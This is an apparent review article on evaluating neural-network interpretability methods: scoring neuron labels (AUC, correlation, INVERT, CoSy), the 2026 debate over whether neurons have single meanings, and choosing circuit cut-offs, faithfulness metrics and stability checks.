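The AUC also has a significance test because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard way to compare two groups by rank. For one neuron, Bykov and colleagues show that a poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all have p-values below 0.005. But INVERT picks the best label out of many, which makes low p-values easier to get. Their dataset has 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, for a total of 1,473 labels. At the usual level of 0.05, about 74 of these would appear significant by chance for a neuron unrelated to any of them.

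A more useful comparison is the highest AUC expected by chance. With 50 images per class, the AUC of a neuron unrelated to the class varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 1,000 classes would reach roughly 0.63. INVERT's labels often score above 0.9, far higher than chance would produce, although searching through long formulas would raise the chance score somewhat.

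Bykov and colleagues tested accuracy on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a class. The table gives the percentage of these neurons that each method labelled correctly.

| Model | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskRCNN ResNet50 | outlining objects | 95.06 | 98.77 |
| FCN ResNet50 | outlining objects | 95.24 | 95.24 |
| ResNet18 | classifying images | 19.2 | 73.2 |
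| GoogleNet | classifying images | 19.7 | 82.2 |
| DenseNet161 | classifying images | 19.1 | 86.9 |

The two methods work about equally well on networks that outline objects, but INVERT works much better on networks that only classify them. Neurons in the middle of a network may be harder to label, since they aren't trained to represent a single class.

### Rare concepts

The AUC has a serious weakness when few images show the concept. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images show it, and that they rank 101st to 110th by the neuron's activation. Each ranks above 9,890 of the 9,990 images without the concept, so the AUC is 9,890/9,990, or about 0.99. Yet none of the neuron's top 100 images show the concept, so an analyst who checked the label against those images would think the method had made a mistake.

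Average precision is also threshold-free, and it reveals the problem. At each correct image in the ranking, it measures the share of images up to that point that are correct, then averages those shares. Here the shares run from 1/101 to 10/110, and their average is about 0.05.

Bykov and colleagues noticed a related problem. Left alone, INVERT tends to choose precise but narrow labels, often a single class. Their remedy is a minimum, α, for the share of images that a label must cover. One neuron in ResNet18 shows the effect:

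| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup (α = 0.5%) | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport or motor vehicle, with cars among the exclusions (α = 1%) | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three labels are reasonable. But the choice between "a few kinds of truck" and "most motor vehicles" now depends on α, so a cut-off on the concept has replaced the cut-off on the neuron.

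### Which scores notice a wrong label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and proposes two tests for any score. The Missing Labels Test removes some of a concept's correct labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds wrong ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Many common scores fail, including the AUC, the difference in mean activation, and any score computed only from highly activating inputs.

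Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 1 on the 10 images that show a concept and 0 on the other 9,990. The table gives several scores for the correct labels, for labels that leave out 5 of the 10 images, and for labels that add 10 wrong images. Ties count as half in the AUC.

| Score | Correct labels | Half missing | Ten wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
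| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Share of active images that have the label | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The AUC barely changes when half of the correct labels are removed, because the 5 unlabelled images are averaged with 9,990 others. If half of all images showed the concept, the same change would lower the AUC to 0.83, so the problem is specific to rare concepts. In practice, labels are missing when the description is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. This barely lowers the AUC, which probably explains why INVERT tends to choose narrow labels.

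Looking only at the active images has the opposite fault. "Animal" would get a perfect score for a dog neuron, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal.

IoU and correlation both detect the two errors in this example, but IoU needs a cut-off, while correlation uses the continuous activations. So it is possible to score a label without deciding when the neuron is on, although the best-known threshold-free score is a poor choice for rare concepts. Correlation has a drawback too, since a few very large activations can dominate it.

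The same faults affect newer methods that accept descriptions in ordinary language. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make pictures that fit a description, then compares the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. It scores the comparison with the AUC and a standardised difference in means. For output neurons in ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for true descriptions and 0.47 for random ones.

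The separation is clear, but a true description is easy to distinguish from a random one. Generated images of poodles would strongly activate a dog neuron, and the few dogs in the control set would hardly lower the AUC, so "poodle" would score nearly as well as "dog". An auditor who wants to know everything that activates a neuron needs a test that distinguishes those two descriptions.

### When does a neuron count as understood?

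The best-known attempt to explain the neurons of a whole language model is *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Researchers still have to decide how high the score must be before they can say that the neuron is understood.

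In the project, 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7. This threshold is a natural choice because a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance in the activations, but it is still a convention.

The 1.7% comes from a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. With random excerpts alone, the share above the same bar fell to 0.2%. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, therefore calls 1.7% the result of the project's "most generous measure".

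*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists this kind of mixed sampling among the methods that fail its checks. In the example with 10,000 images, 10 are wrongly labelled. A sample of the 10 strongest images and 10 random ones would include, on average, only 0.01 wrongly labelled images, so the score would almost never reveal that the description was too broad.

### The 2026 dispute

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 gives much higher figures, but they measure something else:

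| Figure | Model | Unit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | an explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two directions separately. A neuron that responds to one topic when positive and to an unrelated topic when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each, whereas an older method might have counted it as one neuron with two meanings. If 90% of poles had a single meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have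 a single meaning at each pole.

The 2023 test also differs from the second test because it measures how predictable a neuron is, not how unified its meaning is. A neuron with one meaning can get a low score in the 2023 test, because a correct explanation such as "boats" may not predict how strongly the neuron responds to each mention of a boat. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can get a high score if the explanation names both.

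The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is important but some of the excitement is overdone, also points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL figures are more comparable because they describe the same model. Sampling error can't explain the gap between them, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation the analyst includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. In the main estimate, about 7% of poles have two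 related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata also doubts that every neuron should have the same cut-off. A percentile, like the top 0.5% in Network Dissection, doesn't account for how often each neuron is naturally active. The alternative is to keep everything above some fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, but someone still has to choose the fraction.

### Is the definition too loose?

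Nanda objects to the definition of "one meaning", and IBTimes UK adds that Nanda still thinks several of the essay's examples look like neurons with several meanings. This seems to be the central disagreement. Almost any set of inputs has something in common if the description is vague enough, so a loose definition could make every neuron appear to have one meaning.

The essay's most famous case holds up fairly well. A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had long treated as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. This description predicts how the neuron handles other images. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape description is therefore more informative than "cats and cars",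 which would not have predicted the pool tables, or a description so vague that it would not have excluded the Dobermann.

A harder case is a neuron that first responded during training to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats the later responses as extensions of a single function. Each step is easy to follow, but the first and last inputs share neither spelling nor meaning. A researcher would therefore count one meaning if each input only had to be related to the next, but at least two if all the inputs had to have something in common.

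*NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron to have several meanings. It breaks the neuron's behaviour into small conditions that can each be proved false, groups similar conditions into clusters, and treats each cluster as a separate meaning. For example, one neuron can have a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. The number of meanings therefore depends on the clustering algorithm.

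Nanda also worries about completeness. As Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when active together with a neuron for socks. Labeling every neuron correctly would not rule that out, because each label describes a single neuron, not what the network does with the combination.

### Judging a neuron by its effects

One way to make the definition less subjective is to look at what a neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description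 based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that contributed one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would not count as contributing two at once.

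*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also starts from neurons' effects. The researchers traced which other neurons drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, each a set of situations in which the neuron plays the same role. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several meanings, and the researchers acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept.

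Tigges and colleagues then tested written descriptions of the neurons in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

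The first result is the weakest, for the same reason that mixed sampling is weak. "Ships" would be too broad a description of the Titanic neuron, but the judge would still be right most of the time because random text seldom mentions ships. The second result is more convincing because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron, though only where the neuron is strongly active.

### A definition of "on" based on the loss

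Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and set the rest to zero. Removing 92.2% of the activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests a less arbitrary definition of "on", in which a neuron is on for a given token if it is among those that must be kept for the model's loss to stay within a fixed limit.

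Someone still has to choose the limit, and the answer also depends on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Another block, the shared expert, handles every token, and the original test left it untouched. When the shared expert was counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

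inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

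In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the count rose, so larger models look simpler only when measured by share. The count matters more to an engineer who has to read the neurons behind one output, and 286,000 is far too many to read by hand even if each has a single clear meaning.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, and those tokens are often already similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

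None of these experiments repeats the 2023 measurement. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which should help show how far the figure depends on who does the labelling. A simpler check for GPT-2 XL would be to have a current model write the explanations while keeping the 2023 scoring rule and the 0.7 cutoff. Any rise above 1.7% would then come from better explanations and better guesses rather than a new definition of meaning.

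## Where should a circuit end?

Importance scores rank components and connections, but a circuit includes only some of them, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Some published circuits include fewer than 100 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

### Three rules for drawing the line

The best-known automatic method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built to imitate what researchers had been doing by hand. It works as follows:

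1. Start with the whole network and order its components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time and replace what each carries with its value from a counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how far the output is now from the original network's output.
4. If the replacement added less than a tolerance τ to that distance, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

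The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the probability that the whole network gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability that the pruned network gives it. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The tolerance τ limits how much each deletion can increase the distance, but it doesn't limit the total increase. The final distance is the sum of these increases, so 30,000 deletions with τ = 0.001 could in principle add almost 30. Most deletions change almost nothing, but a small τ alone doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

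The order of deletions can matter too. Suppose two connections carry the same information and the network needs only one. ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because deleting both would ruin the output. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected their results.

A simpler rule is to keep the n connections with the highest scores. In the same example, this rule could drop both connections, because patching either one alone has no effect. Similarly, when GPT-2 small has to name who receives something, the attention heads that normally supply the name have backups that take over if researchers disable the main heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary patching gave the main heads an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With various later components also held at their original values so they couldn't compensate,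 the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

The third rule is to set a target for faithfulness, such as 0.85, and take the smallest circuit that reaches it. Since nobody can test every subset of 32,000 connections, this usually means adding connections in order of score until the circuit reaches the target. The circuit's size then varies with the task, but the target is still a cut-off.

Researchers also combine these rules and make the final choice themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran ACDC at many tolerances and looked for circuits that no other circuit beat on both size and closeness to the network. It then required at least 80% of the original accuracy, a KL divergence below 0.5 and a size within an expected range, and a person picked one tolerance per model. The expected size range is the weakest part of this procedure because it builds a guess about the answer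 into the search.

### Measuring every size at once

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the whole network and with an empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the empty circuit. The measure m is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. If m is 4 for the whole network, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the whole network.

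Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, wanted to compare methods without letting the cut-off affect the result. They measure faithfulness at many sizes and report two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of parts that push it towards wrong answers.

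Suppose that two methods produce these circuits:

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.475 = 0.805 for Method A and 0.01 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.75 for Method B. Method A does better on both measures, but only Method B is fully faithful at half size. Somebody who wants a small circuit to read would prefer A, while somebody who needs an exact stand-in for the network would prefer B. The areas rank the methods, but neither person can use them to decide where to end the circuit.

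### Results on the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps, performed best overall. Later in 2025 a workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the competition, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table shows results on the recipient task, and its last two rows are competition entries.

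| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Average of four scoring methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| EAP-IG with better selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

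Exact patching did badly on Qwen's CMD, even though the other methods mostly approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The method in the last row kept the scores but changed how connections were selected. It dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, controlled the balance of positive and negative connections, and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. This helped on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

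Many of the CPR values are above 1, so the circuits often favour the correct answer more strongly than the whole network does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. A curve that averages 2.43 must be at least 1.43 away from 1 on average, so the CPR of 2.43 and the CMD of 0.03 must come from different circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin et al., 2025), the entry in the last row, reports using one selection rule for CMD and another for CPR. Researchers who integrate over sizes don't have to choose a single size, but they still have to choose a selection rule.

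Overshoot has grown since then. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for each component. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, replaces the rest with counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores to improve the answer. This produces one ranking that works for every size. On the benchmark's leaderboard, where a circuit that matched the network perfectly at every size would score 1, the method ranked first with an average score of 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

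A score of 5.6 is impressive if the aim is to find components that promote an answer, but it isn't evidence that the circuits behave like the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues released. Across twelve combinations of model and task, the circuits' average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, which scores groups of attention heads together. Circuits that did nothing until they included the whole network would have scored better, at about 0.75.

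### The settings that remain

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Four of these are at or below 1%, but the range from 0.1% to 1% covers less than a hundredth of the total width. The measurement at 50% has a weight of 0.40 and the one at 100% has a weight of 0.25. Faithfulness at 100% is always 1, so every method gets 0.25 from that measurement, however good its ranking is. Arora and colleagues point this out for a random ranking. It also explains why random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in Mueller and colleagues' tests.

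The spacing of the measured points can change which method wins. If nobody had measured the two methods in the earlier example at 0.1, straight lines from 0 to 0.5 would give A an area of 0.70 and B an area of 0.75, so B would win.

Both 2026 papers propose a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Arora and colleagues apply it to the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the correct answer, which avoids overshoot because a share can't exceed 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep faithfulness but cap it at 1. They compare two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards and another that recovers nothing until about 1% of the components and then overshoots:

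| Measure (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Capped faithfulness, logarithmic scale | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The logarithmic score seems better for anyone who wants to understand the circuit, since half a network is not much easier to understand than all of it. But a logarithmic scale can't start at zero, so somebody has to choose the smallest circuit size to include. Starting at 0.1% of the network gives two thirds of the weight to circuits below 10%, while starting at 10% gives them none.

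A circuit's size can be counted in several ways. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, and a fraction of a component's neurons as the same fraction of those connections. Including a whole component therefore adds a lot to a circuit's size, which Mueller and colleagues think is why circuits made of whole components did poorly. Suppose that Method A selects whole components, and that its first 10% of components have 30% of the connections, while its first 50% have 50%. When size is counted by connections instead of components, its faithfulness of 0.6 moves from a size of 0.1 to 0.3. Its area then falls from 0.805 to 0.715, which puts it below Method B even though its circuits are the same.

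### Replacing the excluded parts

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it, a step called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two did this the same way. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, whether they used an average or a value from another prompt, and whether they did so at every token or only at some.

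These details greatly affected the score of the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which was found by hand for the recipient task. Its discoverers replaced whole components with averages at specific tokens and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0% with other reasonable procedures. Replacing connections instead of components raised the score, and using values from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered it.

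The percentage of the network's logit difference that a circuit recovers even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues also found prompts on which the real circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit and the network behave differently on many prompts.

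Miller and colleagues show that the true circuit itself can depend on the test used to measure it. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under that test. It does count when the test sets the value to zero, because that destroys the position information.

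Conmy and colleagues used the circuit defined by setting activations to zero as the correct answer, but searched by replacing activations with values from other inputs, and their algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. The correct circuit depends on the choice of baseline, as attributions do in integrated gradients.

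### Networks with a known circuit

When the correct circuit is known, the AUC can measure how well a ranking separates the circuit's connections from the rest, without requiring a choice of circuit size. Conmy and colleagues used this test with circuits found by hand, and *IBCircuit* (2026) still uses a similar one, varying the share of components from 10% to 100%. But a method that corrected a mistake in a hand-found circuit would get a lower score.

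Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a known program to particular components. During training, they swapped a step's values between two inputs in the program, made the same swap in the components assigned to that step, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. They also swapped the values of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output, to stop the network from computing part of the program there.

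On the 16 networks in the main test, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand was much less clear. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because training had left these networks with very small gradients.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for the recipient task. A variant of EAP-IG had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random rankings and only 0.28 for exact patching. So ranking connections by their exact individual effects can identify a circuit less accurately than ranking them at random, at least in this one artificial network.

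The AUC also overstates a method's accuracy when the circuit is a tiny part of the network, as it did for rare concepts. This matters less for Gupta and colleagues' networks, which are very small. They warn that each network performs only one task, so success on them may not carry over to large models. Setting some components outside the intended circuits to zero also affected the output, so what counts as part of these known circuits depends on the replacement method too.

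### A conclusion that survives the choice

A researcher who has no known circuit to compare against can still check whether a conclusion holds at several circuit sizes. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether language models handle language and arithmetic with separate circuits. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, then tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another.

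Kisako and colleagues first kept the top 2.5% of connections. The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words behaved alike. Arithmetic circuits did poorly on language tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, and language circuits did poorly on arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the analysis with the top 5% of connections, and again with the smallest circuit for each task that had a faithfulness above 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, the model for which they show these checks in detail, language and arithmetic remained largely separate each time.

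Some smaller findings changed with the adaptive size. At the fixed size of 2.5%, the circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words could also do some arithmetic. It could do less at the adaptive size, probably because the fixed size had included connections that weren't needed for spelling. The similarity between the spelling circuit and the one for word problems also changed. The broad separation is therefore much safer to cite than the details of which tasks group together.

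Overlap between circuits rises with their size, even when their connections are chosen at random. Two random selections that each keep a share p of the connections have an expected Jaccard index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.013 at 2.5% and 0.026 at 5%. If a very small overlap doubles, size alone could therefore be the cause. Comparing how well circuits perform each other's tasks is more informative, but all three versions used EAP-IG scores and the same kind of counterfactual replacement, so they test only the choice of size.

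## Do circuits stay the same when data or settings change?

Two researchers who use the same selection rule and circuit size can still get different circuits if they score connections on different prompts. A connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers average it over a sample to estimate its effect on the task as a whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* argues that a circuit is therefore a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report its uncertainty.

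### How scores vary between prompts

The researchers measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small on the recipient task and on a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, the fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the real variation.

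Averaging removes much of this noise. Suppose the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts equals its mean. Over 100 prompts, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of the mean. The connection will then drop out of the circuit in about 16% of samples if the cut-off is 10% below its true score, but almost never if the cut-off is half its true score.

### Resampling the prompts

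To see how much whole circuits change, the researchers ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the same two tasks plus subject–verb agreement. Their main test was the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset until the new dataset is the same size, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets and repeated the whole procedure on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

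| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, recipient | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, recipient | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
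| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

The overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. In the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

This gap is surprising because the bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh samples, so it should change a circuit about as much as new prompts do. In Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the bootstrap circuits were also worse at reproducing the whole model's answers, differing on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. Resampling alone probably wouldn't cause such a large difference, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The figures are good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but weak evidence that rewording prompts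 is safer than resampling them.

Only one circuit in the table meets the proposed standard for stability, an average above 0.8 under the bootstrap. It is the circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small, and it has one connection.

Like any cut-off on the Jaccard index, this one is stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of 7 connections that differ in one connection each have a Jaccard index of 6/8, or 0.75, and fail. Two circuits of 1,000 connections can differ in 111 each and still pass. Most circuits in the study had fewer than 35 connections.

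### Changing the method

The choice of method can matter more than the sample. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers compared seven versions of the procedure with the most typical circuit for each task. On the later-year task, the typical version summed the scores over prompts and replaced activations with averages, while another version took the median score and replaced activations with values from counterfactual prompts. The two circuits shared three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the recipient task, changing how the gradient was averaged produced a circuit that shared one connection with the typical one, for an index of 0.071. The circuits were much more similar on subject–verb agreement, where the lowest index was 0.53.

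Some low Jaccard values are mostly due to a difference in circuit size. In Llama-3.2-1B, one version returned 448 connections for the recipient task and the typical version returned 7. Their Jaccard index was 7/448, or 0.016, which is the highest possible for those sizes, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Anyone who reports a Jaccard index should also report both circuit sizes.

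A more useful way to report the same study's results is to count how often each connection appears across circuits. The researchers extracted 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The connection from the neurons in layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5%. Each run still used a cut-off, but researchers can publish these frequencies without declaring any one circuit correct.

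### A steadier way to score connections

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change between the two prompts by its average slope. This gives every step between the prompts the same weight, even if the activation moves a long way in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues' alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change that happened in that step:

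CEAP score = Σₖ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation at step k, and gₖ is the slope of the output with respect to that activation.

In an example adapted from their proof, activation A rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while its slope is 1, 0 and 1. Activation B rises by 1 in each step, and its slope is always 1/3.

| | Real effect on output | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation A | 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
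| Activation B | 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |

EAP-IG ranks A first, although B has the larger effect, because it counts A's movement even when the output is not responding to A. Most of A's movement happened under that condition.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks activations by the size of their effects when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in real networks, which also combine branches in other ways. Wu and colleagues regard ranking correctly on sums as a minimum requirement, which is reasonable because a method that fails on simple sums is hard to trust on more complicated networks.

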